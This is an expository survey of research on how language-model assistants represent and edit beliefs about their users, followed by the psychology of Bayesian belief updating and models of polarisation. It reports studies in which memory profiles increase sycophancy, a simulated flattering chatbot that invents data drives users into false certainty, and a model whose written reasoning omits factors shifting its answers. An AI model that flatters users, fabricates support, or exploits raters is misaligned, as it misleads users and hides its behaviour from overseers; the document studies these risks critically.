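Tutoring systems were built around an explicit student model, whereas a language model's estimates of its user's traits are spread across its internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) made some of these estimates visible in a prototype called TalkTuner. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to read the user's age, gender, education and social class from LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained the probes on conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics.

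The dashboard showed the most likely value of each attribute, with a confidence percentage. When a user changed a value, the software shifted the model's internal activity toward the new value and generated a new answer. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

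Chen and colleagues tried the dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Although that was wrong, the dashboard correctly showed the assumption behind the suggestions, which he needed to know to correct it.

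TalkTuner users could see and change the entries, but could not see which of their remarks had led to each one. The entries were demographic, so they did not record how strongly a user believed something or why.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made the readings more flexible and the tests stricter. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) inferred a model's guesses about a user from its answers to follow-up questions. For example, its directions for renewing a driving licence may show which country it thinks the user lives in. They also trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's internal activity. On real conversations, the decoder's answer about the user's gender matched the guess inferred from the model's answers 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with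 56% for asking the model directly.

Choi and colleagues also require that editing the decoded attribute changes the model's behaviour. A decoder that read one middle layer could often identify an attribute, but editing the attribute reliably changed the model's behaviour only when the decoder read all the layers.

The method in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* gives better control by compressing the model's picture of the user into 128 numbers that software can read and rewrite. In Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting these numbers changed the targeted guess 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the model's uncompressed activity. However, rewriting them also changed untargeted attributes 37% of the time, so a user who corrected the model's guess about their income might unknowingly alter its guess about their education.

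In the same work, probes trained on artificial statements about users scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but only 0.43 on guesses the model had formed in natural conversations. Scores on artificial statements can therefore overstate how well a probe works in natural conversations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. One model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker, and the researchers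 then found training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

The descriptions are a good source of hypotheses but a poor record to show users, because they often contain invented details. In a belief model, an invented detail might be a source that the user never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes instead of trusting individual claims. Editing the descriptions was also unreliable. In one test, changing a planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the model's output only about half the time.

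Most of this research concerns who the user is rather than what they believe. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) notes that earlier work on how models represent beliefs internally used stories about other people, which is a different task from tracking what the user believes during a conversation.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for these methods. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the names and backgrounds of 280 users. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and 5 points lower with one researcher. The available summaries of Claude's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials. The shifts are mostly small, but someone who read only the reasoning would have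 missed them.

An explicit record outside the language model is easier to trace and edit than any of these readings. But the language model still processes the conversation, so it can form a separate representation of the user and respond based on that instead of the record. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues) addresses a simpler version of this problem with a recommender built around a profile that users can edit. A chat assistant can't work from a profile alone, because it has to read the user's messages. Developers could instead use the interpretability methods to check whether the model's internal representation still contains a belief that the user has removed from the record.

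### When a profile makes an assistant more agreeable

Even an accurate record can affect behaviour in the wrong way. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five language models either a student's full conversation history or a *memory profile*, a summary of what the history revealed about the student.

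The models answered ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the rate of sycophantic replies without any history and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
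|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The prompt that supplied a profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction contributed more to the profiles' large effect than the information in them. In the two models they checked, understanding the student's personality more accurately did not significantly increase agreement. Even unrelated conversations with no information about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

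A second experiment is more worrying for belief modelling, because models mirrored students' views more when they had inferred the students' politics very accurately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history had no significant effect overall. But explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

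This is a correlation across a small group of students, and describing a policy that someone likes differs from telling them something false. The models date from 2025, and the researchers built the memory profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial products. Still, the study gives no reason to expect that a more accurate model of the user will make an assistant more truthful. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a profile does not always make an assistant more agreeable.

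### Using the record without flattering the user

A belief model could avoid this problem if the record influenced how the assistant explains something but not what it concludes. Without looking at the user's record, the assistant would first estimate the probability that the supplement works, and get 0.02. It would then use the record to choose an explanation suited to the user's own reasons. Ana, Ben and Caro would each get a different explanation, but all three would hear that the supplement almost certainly does not work.

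Developers could test this by asking the same question with different users' records attached. If the assistant gives the supplement a 2% chance for a sceptic and a 30% chance for Ana, the record is affecting the conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar check for sycophancy, where a system compares its reply with one generated without any context.

The test needs an exception for evidence. If Ana reports that she developed a rash after taking the supplement, the assistant should take this into account, because it is evidence about the supplement and not just about her. The test records should therefore contain the same relevant facts but different user opinions. This requires keeping evidence and credences in separate entries, which an ordinary memory profile does not do. A profile that says "Ana is enthusiastic about supplements" records her attitude but little evidence about the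 supplements.

Separating the two steps does not remove the incentive to flatter. Choi and colleagues point out that an accurate user model helps a language model earn reward legitimately, but also helps it exploit the rater. If training still rewards approval, the assistant may keep its conclusion at 0.02 and learn to mention it only in passing. Testing only the stated number would miss this, so developers would also have to check what users believe after reading the reply.

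### Privacy and manipulation

A belief model holds more sensitive information than a list of preferences. It may contain a user's political and medical beliefs, whom they trust, and which mistakes they tend to make. Seven of the 19 people who tried TalkTuner worried about privacy, some because companies might use the information for advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them. But some also valued the dashboard for showing what the chatbot had inferred. One said that if the model of her was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

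The entries that help an assistant correct a mistake would also help someone exploit it. Ana's record shows that she does not check whether reports share a source. A seller who knew only this could publish one invented testimonial under two names. If Ana treated the two as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds would rise from 9:4 to 81:4, and her credence from 0.69 to 0.95. The assistant could also misuse such a record. Choi and colleagues warn that a model that tracks what a user knows might give wrong answers to people who are unlikely to check them.

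Jain and colleagues want chatbots to show which stored details they used in each reply, and to let users limit how much the chatbot personalises its answers. Choi and colleagues suggest blocking personalisation based on attributes the user did not intend to disclose. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* warns against using its extracted profiles to make decisions about individuals. Conati and colleagues list who has access as one of the basic design choices for an open learner model. For a belief model, a strict rule would give access only to the user and the assistant, and never to advertisers.

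Choi and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Ana would probably endorse a question about her friends' source, and would certainly object to the duplicated testimonial. The rule is less useful against flattery, because some people might knowingly choose an assistant that agrees with them. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly.

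Deleting a belief is difficult because an assistant that keeps the conversation can infer it again. If Ana removes the entry about her friends but the assistant can still read her messages about them, the entry may return the next day. To delete the belief properly, the assistant would also have to stop using the messages it inferred the belief from, which is another reason to link every entry to its evidence.

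## How far people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule

An assistant that tracks a user's beliefs over time has to predict how new evidence will change them. The models so far have mostly assumed that it does so roughly as Bayes' rule says. Psychologists have argued about this assumption for decades, partly because the statement "people are Bayesian" can mean three things:

1. People's judgements match what Bayes' rule predicts from their priors and evidence.
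2. People reach those judgements by carrying out a Bayesian calculation in their heads.
3. People ought to update by Bayes' rule.

People's judgements could match Bayes' rule without anyone computing it, just as a player can run to where a ball will land without solving the equations of motion. People may also be obliged to follow the rule even if they rarely manage to.

Fidelity requires that the first claim is true or that the belief model includes a reliable description of how it fails. It does not require the second claim. Truth-accuracy requires something like the third claim, because the assistant has to work out which credence the user's evidence supports. If people ought to follow Bayes' rule but don't, the assistant needs one rule to predict what the user will believe and another to work out what the evidence supports. If it used the same rule for both, it would miss the user's errors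 in reasoning.

### Everyday predictions

The best-known evidence that people's judgements match Bayes' rule comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single number, such as how much a film will take altogether if it has taken $10 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is 18 now. They told the students to use their intuition and avoid complicated calculations.

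For the Bayesian answers, the prior was the real distribution of each quantity, taken mostly from public records. The researchers assumed that someone is equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings, so a film with a total of T has a probability proportional to 1/T of being at any particular earlier amount. Most films earn little and a few earn a great deal, so the prior for a total of T falls in proportion to T^−γ, where γ is a constant. Multiplying the two and taking the median gives:

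best guess = 2^(1/γ) × amount so far

For real films, the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should end at about $60 million. Multiplying by 1.5 doesn't work for life spans, since it would mean that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15. Life spans cluster around 75, so the best guess is that a man of 18 or 39 will live to about 75, and that a man of 96 will live a little past his current age.

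The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives, and close to them for the baking times of cakes. They were too high for the reigns of pharaohs. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 students how long a pharaoh typically ruled, the median answer of 30 years was also too high. A model with that mistaken prior fitted the predictions well.

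However, each student gave only one prediction per quantity, so the match was between Bayes' rule and the group as a whole. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, simulated people who could remember only two examples of anything. Asked how long a man of 50 will live, a simulated person who remembers deaths at 40 and 80 ignores the first and answers 80. If neither example is large enough, the person adds 30% to the number in the question. For six of the eight quantities, the median answers of these simulated crowds were closer to the students' than the Bayesian predictions were. A crowd can apparently reproduce the whole distribution of poem lengths even if each member remembers only two poems.

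Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested individuals in *The Wisdom of Individuals* by asking 35 people 20 linked questions about each quantity. If someone predicted that a man would die at 80, their next question on life spans was about a man of some random age up to 80. A person who relied on the same two memories throughout would soon keep repeating the smaller one, whereas a person who drew each answer at random from the posterior would keep giving varied answers, whose distribution would gradually approach their prior.

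The Bayesian model predicted people's answers better than the two-memory model. Over the last ten rounds, the average gap between predicted and actual answers was 11 for the Bayesian model and 30 for the two-memory model, although the two-memory model did slightly better on poems and life spans. This is good evidence against the idea that people rely on a fixed pair of memories, but weaker evidence against the idea that they recall a fresh pair for each question. The difference between a Bayesian and someone who recalls fresh pairs may not matter much for a belief model, because both would give different answers to the same question on different days.

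### Neglecting the prior

People often do worse when they receive the probabilities explicitly. In a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read a personality description and judged whether the person was a lawyer or an engineer. Some heard that 70% of the people in the pool were engineers, and others that 70% were lawyers. These proportions barely affected their judgements, which depended almost entirely on how well the description fitted the stereotype, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *What is Base rate neglect In Behavioral Economics?* If a description fitted both professions equally well, the first group should have put the chance that the person was an engineer at 70%, and the second group at 30%.

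This error is called *base-rate neglect*. In the supplement example, the user starts with odds of 1 to 4 and hears a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, so their credence should rise from 0.2 to 0.43. If the user ignores the prior, the odds become 3 to 1 and the credence 0.75. Many people fall somewhere in between, so economists often use a formula with two weights, following work by David Grether in 1980:

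posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

Under Bayes' rule, *a* and *b* are both 1, while under complete base-rate neglect *a* is 0. If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 1, the user would end at odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6.

Experience does not reliably correct this error. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people repeated feedback on such a problem. Most participants neglected the base rate at first, and learning was slow and partial even after 200 rounds. The researchers suggest that misunderstanding the problem makes people confident in their first answer, so they pay less attention to the feedback. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued, however, that such errors shrink when people see frequencies, such as "30 out of 100", instead of probabilities.

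Other experiments found that people updated their beliefs too little. Ward Edwards described a typical one in 1968. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each chip before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)^4, or about 30, so the probability that it is the mostly red bag is 0.97. People typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8, and Edwards called this insufficient updating *conservatism*. Base-rate neglect cannot contribute to the error because the bags were equally likely at the start. An answer of 0.75 corresponds to a *b* of about 0.3.

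### Weak and strong evidence

Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, surveyed this literature and concluded that people mostly infer too little from evidence. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the experiments in which people saw a single piece of evidence of this simple kind had never used evidence that pointed the right way less than 60% of the time.

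One experiment used 500 participants and two decks of cards, one green and one purple. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the same proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The share of each deck's more common suit ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%, which gave 16 strengths of evidence. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, awkward sizes that kept people from simply reading off the answer. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a large bonus.

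Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move depended too little on the strength of the evidence. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average response followed this curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

Applying the curve to cards of different strengths gives:

| Share of the main suit, and correct credence | Typical credence | Weight on the evidence |
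|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95.3% | 88% | 0.68 |

The weight is *b* in the earlier formula, so people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest cards as only about two-thirds as strong as they were.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the curve by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough estimate of its strength, so they adjust that estimate towards a typical strength. This exaggerates weak evidence and understates strong evidence. The exponent shows how rough the estimates are and would be 1 for someone who made no errors. Practice reduced the distortion, as this explanation predicts, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test also showed less of it. Adjusting an unreliable estimate towards a typical value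 is consistent with Bayes' rule, so people may depart from the rule when updating their beliefs because they follow it when estimating the strength of the evidence.

The pattern also appeared outside the card game. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, overreacted to baskets in the first quarter of an imaginary game, when one basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. In a further card experiment that varied the starting odds, the average weight on the prior was 0.98, so participants showed almost no base-rate neglect.

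Suppose a user has a credence of 0.69 that the supplement works, then reads about a trial whose result is 20 times as likely if the supplement doesn't work. By Bayes' rule, their credence should fall to 0.10. With the typical distortion, it falls only to 0.23. The user may also look for the wrong evidence. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could buy cards before guessing bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones.

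Still, the pattern has exceptions. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people who saw the same information reacted too little when judging the underlying situation and too much when forecasting the next outcome. In the supplement example, a user might react too little to a report when judging whether the supplement works, but too much when forecasting whether they will catch a cold this winter. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. According to Bordalo et al., in *How People Use Statistics*, people's mistakes vary even between versions of the same problem.

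### Could any answer look Bayesian?

A user who gives a probability of 0.75 after one report with a likelihood ratio of 3 has neglected the base rate if their prior was 0.2, but has updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires if it was 0.5. A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the answer can therefore make almost anyone appear to follow Bayes' rule.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argue in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers often adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties assigned to mistakes to fit the data, and that simpler, non-Bayesian models frequently do as well. Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a related criticism in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They object to work that describes an ideal solution and ignores how the mind reaches it, because much of the explanation is then hidden in the choice of prior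 and hypotheses. They want psychologists to keep using Bayesian models but combine them with theories of memory, attention and other mental processes.

In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (2013), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis say that researchers may choose tasks where people do well. For example, people judge fairly accurately whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many expect a ball leaving a curved tube to keep curving. They also point out that studies make different assumptions about how people choose answers based on their beliefs. Some assume that people always give the most probable answer, and others that people give each answer in proportion to its probability. A model can fit the data under one assumption but not the other.

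Noah Goodman, Michael Frank and colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). They argue that researchers choose tasks to test particular ideas about what people know, and that a model may be useful even if people aren't optimal at everything. They also defend psychology's standard assumption that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. With this assumption, they argue, a model of communication that Marcus and Davis singled out fits well.

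The reply is convincing about noisy choices, because any model of behaviour has to allow for them. The critics are more convincing about priors, unless someone measures the prior separately. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this for most of their quantities, so the objection weakens their result less than it weakens many others. Their evidence on pharaohs' reigns is weaker, because they asked people about typical reigns only after the true distribution had failed to fit. Task selection is also a problem in the sceptical literature, where decades of experiments supported underreaction partly because they left out weak evidence.

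### Beliefs people defend

All these experiments concern beliefs that people don't mind changing. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2019) that people update differently when a belief is central to their sense of who they are. In his view, a "psychological immune system" protects such beliefs from threatening evidence, and it serves the person's emotional well-being more than accuracy.

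In a 1975 experiment, Daniel Batson gave religious teenagers a made-up report of evidence against the resurrection. Those who believed that Jesus was divine and accepted the report as true expressed stronger belief afterwards. A choice of prior cannot explain this. If someone thinks a report is more likely if their belief is false, Bayes' rule requires their credence to fall, whatever it was before. A Bayesian could answer that the teenagers did not really accept the report, or that their answers expressed loyalty rather than a probability. Either is possible, but each makes the Bayesian account harder to test.

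Reactions this strong seem to be rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more. But Mandelbaum's argument doesn't depend on such reactions, because people can also protect a belief by avoiding evidence or finding fault with it. Ana, from the supplement example, would probably give up her belief without much distress, but someone who sells the supplement for a living might not. An assistant that assumes both update in the ordinary way will overestimate how easily the seller will change their mind.

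### The cost of computing

The number of possible combinations of beliefs is also a reason to doubt that people carry out exact Bayesian calculations. Thirty yes-or-no beliefs have about a billion combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A Bayesian network with few connections avoids listing them all, but not every network does.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find out whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions. Some nodes stand for the choices, others for the conditions, and a final node is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that the final node is true is above zero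 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always computed that probability quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly.

One way to repair the Bayesian account is to assume that people approximate Bayes' rule by *sampling*. They would imagine a few possibilities, drawn in proportion to their probability, and base their answers on those. This would explain why the answers that Lewandowsky and colleagues collected looked like random draws from the posterior.

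*Resource-rational analysis* asks how many samples are worth taking. Rane and colleagues describe resource-rational people as thinking and acting rationally within their limits of time, memory and attention. A simple version of the calculation is:

net benefit of n samples = value of a right answer × P(right answer with n samples) − n × cost of one sample

Suppose a user's evidence supports a credence of 0.69 that the supplement works, and the user answers yes or no by the majority of their samples. With one sample, they say yes 69% of the time, and their chance of being right is 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%. With three samples it is 60%, and with unlimited samples it is 69%. If a right answer is worth 1 and each sample subtracts 0.02, the net benefit is 0.55 with one sample and 0.54 with three, so the user should stop at one. If a right answer were worth 10, nine samples would be better than one.

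The formula predicts that casual answers will be erratic and that people will be more consistent when the stakes are higher. A related prediction is that people will update less when evidence takes more effort to use. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment and found that it held. People who overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs also updated less, which fits the theory because new information seems less valuable to someone who thinks they already know the answer.

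However, approximation does not solve the problem in general. *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, 2011) shows that even finding an explanation close to the most probable one can be NP-hard. Rejection sampling, for example, can become impractically slow because it keeps only the simulated runs that match the evidence. If the evidence consists of ten independent details that each appear in 20% of runs, only about one run in ten million matches them all.

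Kwisthout and colleagues recommend looking for restrictions that make a problem easy, such as a network with few connections and few possible values for each variable. People's reasoning is probably approximately Bayesian only on problems with such restrictions, if at all. A belief model that the assistant recomputes during a conversation also needs these restrictions.

### Choosing an update rule for the assistant

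In the bakery example from Rane and colleagues, an observer who overlooks Alice's ignorance of the shortcut misjudges what she prefers. An assistant that assumes perfect updating can similarly misjudge what a user believes. Suppose the assistant knows that a user first gave a claim a probability of 0.2, and after one friend's report the user says 0.75. The user gave the report a likelihood ratio of 3 and ignored the prior. An assistant that assumes Bayes' rule will infer a likelihood ratio of 12 and conclude that the user has great faith in the friend. It will then explain why one friend's experience is weak evidence, when the user needed a reminder of how doubtful they had been before the report.

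The assistant could estimate the weights *a* and *b* for each user, but it would need more than one answer to determine both. A user who ignores the prior (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) would answer 0.75, and so would a user who uses the prior correctly but overreacts to the report (*a* = 1, *b* = 2.26). A second question with a prior of 0.5 and the same strength of evidence would distinguish them, because the first user would again answer 0.75 and the second would answer 0.92. This works only if the assistant knows the prior and the likelihood ratio. If it has to infer those too, it is fitting four numbers to one answer and again cannot determine them uniquely.

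More flexible rules make this worse. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study one that goes back to work by Edwards and Lawrence Phillips in the 1960s:

new credence = (1 − γ) × old credence + γ × Bayesian credence

γ is the share of the change in belief prescribed by Bayes' rule that a person actually makes. A user who should move from 0.2 to 0.43 but stops at 0.31 has a γ of about 0.5, and one who moves to 0.5 has a γ of about 1.3. Bervoets and colleagues let γ depend on the current belief and the latest observation, and show that the rule can then describe underreaction, overreaction, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. That generality suits a mathematical theory, but an assistant that fitted a new γ to every answer could match anything the user said and so could not predict what they would say next.

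A single fixed setting for how far each user departs from Bayes' rule is too rigid, because the errors vary with the question. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) predict that people overreact when a problem is complex or the evidence is noisy or surprising, and underreact when the problem is simple and the evidence is precise or expected. A user's answers to simple questions about card decks might therefore be of little use for predicting how they will respond to a friend's story about a supplement.

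A reasonable compromise is to start with an update rule based on the average distortions that experiments have measured for similar questions, and to adjust it only when several of the user's answers don't fit. Developers can then test the rule by having the assistant predict the user's next credence before asking for it. These predictions should be more accurate than those made by plain Bayes' rule or by assuming that the user will not change their mind. If they are not, the assistant should ask the user what they now believe and leave the update rule out of the record.

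## How rational updating can still lead to false beliefs

A user who follows Bayes' rule exactly can still become confident in something false, because the result depends on which evidence reaches them and on what they assume about where it came from. An assistant therefore can't rely on correcting a user's errors in updating and leaving the rest to the evidence.

### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

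*Belief polarisation* occurs when two people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and both become more confident. Psychologists often treated it as a clear sign of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two made-up studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of their original views.

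Perfect Bayesians could do the same, according to Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. They could not do it in a network with only a claim and the evidence for it, because two people who agree on the likelihood ratio must move in the same direction. Polarisation becomes possible when something else also affects the evidence. In one example, this is expert opinion. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the death penalty agree on these probabilities:

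| Does it deter crime? | Do most experts think so? | Chance that a study finds deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% |

Studies usually reach the correct result when the experts are right, but when the experts are wrong, their bias makes the results equally likely to be right or wrong. The supporter has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime and 0.2 that most experts think it does. The opponent's credences are 0.2 and 0.8, so each thinks most experts probably disagree with them.

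Now both read one study that finds deterrence and one that does not. This pair of results has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong, so it is evidence that the experts are wrong. For the supporter:

P(both results | it deters) = 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

P(both results | it does not) = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

The likelihood ratio of about 1.8 raises the supporter's credence from 0.80 to 0.88. The same calculation lowers the opponent's from 0.20 to 0.12, so one of them has moved away from the truth without making a reasoning error.

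Beliefs can diverge without carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to suitable networks, beliefs diverged in 5–12% of trials. They do not claim to have explained the 1979 result, since nobody knows what its participants assumed.

They therefore ran an experiment that controlled participants' background beliefs. The 417 participants judged which of two classes of disease a patient had, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test indicated a common disease and the other a rare one, so a Bayesian would dismiss the test indicating the rare disease and become surer of the original diagnosis. When the researchers pointed out that the tests could not both be right, 43% of participants became surer, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that prompt, the most common response was to become less sure. Some people seem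 to reason as the network predicts, but many do not.

Outside the laboratory, the important background belief is often trust. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told people in the United States and Australia that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The message generally increased acceptance of this claim, but among Americans who strongly supported free markets, those who saw it accepted the claim less than those who did not. The researchers fitted a network that included support for free markets and trust in climate scientists. In this network, the reversal came from people who distrusted the scientists and expected them to agree even if the claim was false.

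The evidence for this reversal is thin. It comes from 325 Americans, the researchers compared different people instead of following the same people over time, and the relevant test for acceptance narrowly missed statistical significance. In larger studies, corrections rarely backfire. Still, the network shows why an assistant needs to record whom a user trusts. If it records only how strongly the user believes a claim, it could wrongly predict the direction in which that belief will change.

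*Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which fully rational agents split into factions despite seeing identical data, and further evidence can entrench the split. One way to resolve it is for the agents to agree first on the background beliefs that determine how much the evidence counts.

These models can't explain how a rational person could expect their own beliefs to shift in a particular direction, a limit that is central to Dorst's argument in *Rational Polarization*. A Bayesian's present credence must equal the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they could predict that they would become more convinced, they should be more convinced already. For example, the user who gives the supplement a credence of 0.2 expects a favourable report from their friend with probability 0.28, which would raise their credence to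 0.43. Otherwise it would fall to 0.11. The average is 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11 = 0.20.

People's beliefs often move in predictable directions, for example when they live among others who share their politics. Dorst concludes that this cannot be rational under standard Bayesian models, whatever the person's background beliefs, and his own argument that it can be rational gives up some of the standard assumptions. The limit that standard models place on predictable shifts in belief gives an assistant's user some protection, but only if the user is right about how the assistant chooses what to tell them.

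### Talking to a chatbot that flatters

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a perfectly Bayesian user is wrong about exactly that. The user talks to a chatbot about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. **The user states an opinion.** They pick it at random in proportion to their credence, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
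2. **The bot draws two data points.** Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. The user does not see them.
3. **The bot chooses a reply.** An impartial bot reports one of the two points at random. A sycophantic bot sends whatever reply would most raise the user's credence in the opinion they have just stated, even if it has to invent the data.
4. **The user updates by Bayes' rule.** A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial.

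The bot does not know the truth and is not trying to convince the user of anything. The user starts at 50-50, and each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in one direction or the other. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user needs 12 more replies in favour of it than against it, since 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot flattered, from never to always, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a *catastrophic delusional spiral*. This almost never happened with an impartial bot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a bot that always flattered. Even 10% flattery raised the rate significantly. A bot that invented replies at random, ignoring the user's opinion, caused fewer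 spirals.

An obvious remedy is to make the bot truthful, so that it can choose which data point to report but cannot invent one. This lowered the rate of spirals, but the rate still rose with flattery. Suppose the bot always flatters. If the user voices the false view, the bot can support it whenever at least one of the two points does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the user voices the true view, the bot has to contradict it only when both points support the falsehood, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16. For a user with a credence of *c* in the falsehood:

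P(reply supports the falsehood) = 0.64*c* + 0.16(1 − *c*)

When the user is at 50-50, the probability that a reply supports the falsehood is 0.40, the same as for an impartial bot, so nothing looks wrong at first. But once the user's confidence in the falsehood, *c*, passes about 0.71, more than half of the replies support it, and the user's confidence tends to keep growing. A user who starts at 0.50 reaches 0.77 after receiving three more misleading replies than accurate ones.

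Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a similar tipping point with a differential equation. Let *H* be the natural logarithm of the user's odds on the false view. If the user has no initial bias:

rate of change of *H* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh(*H*)

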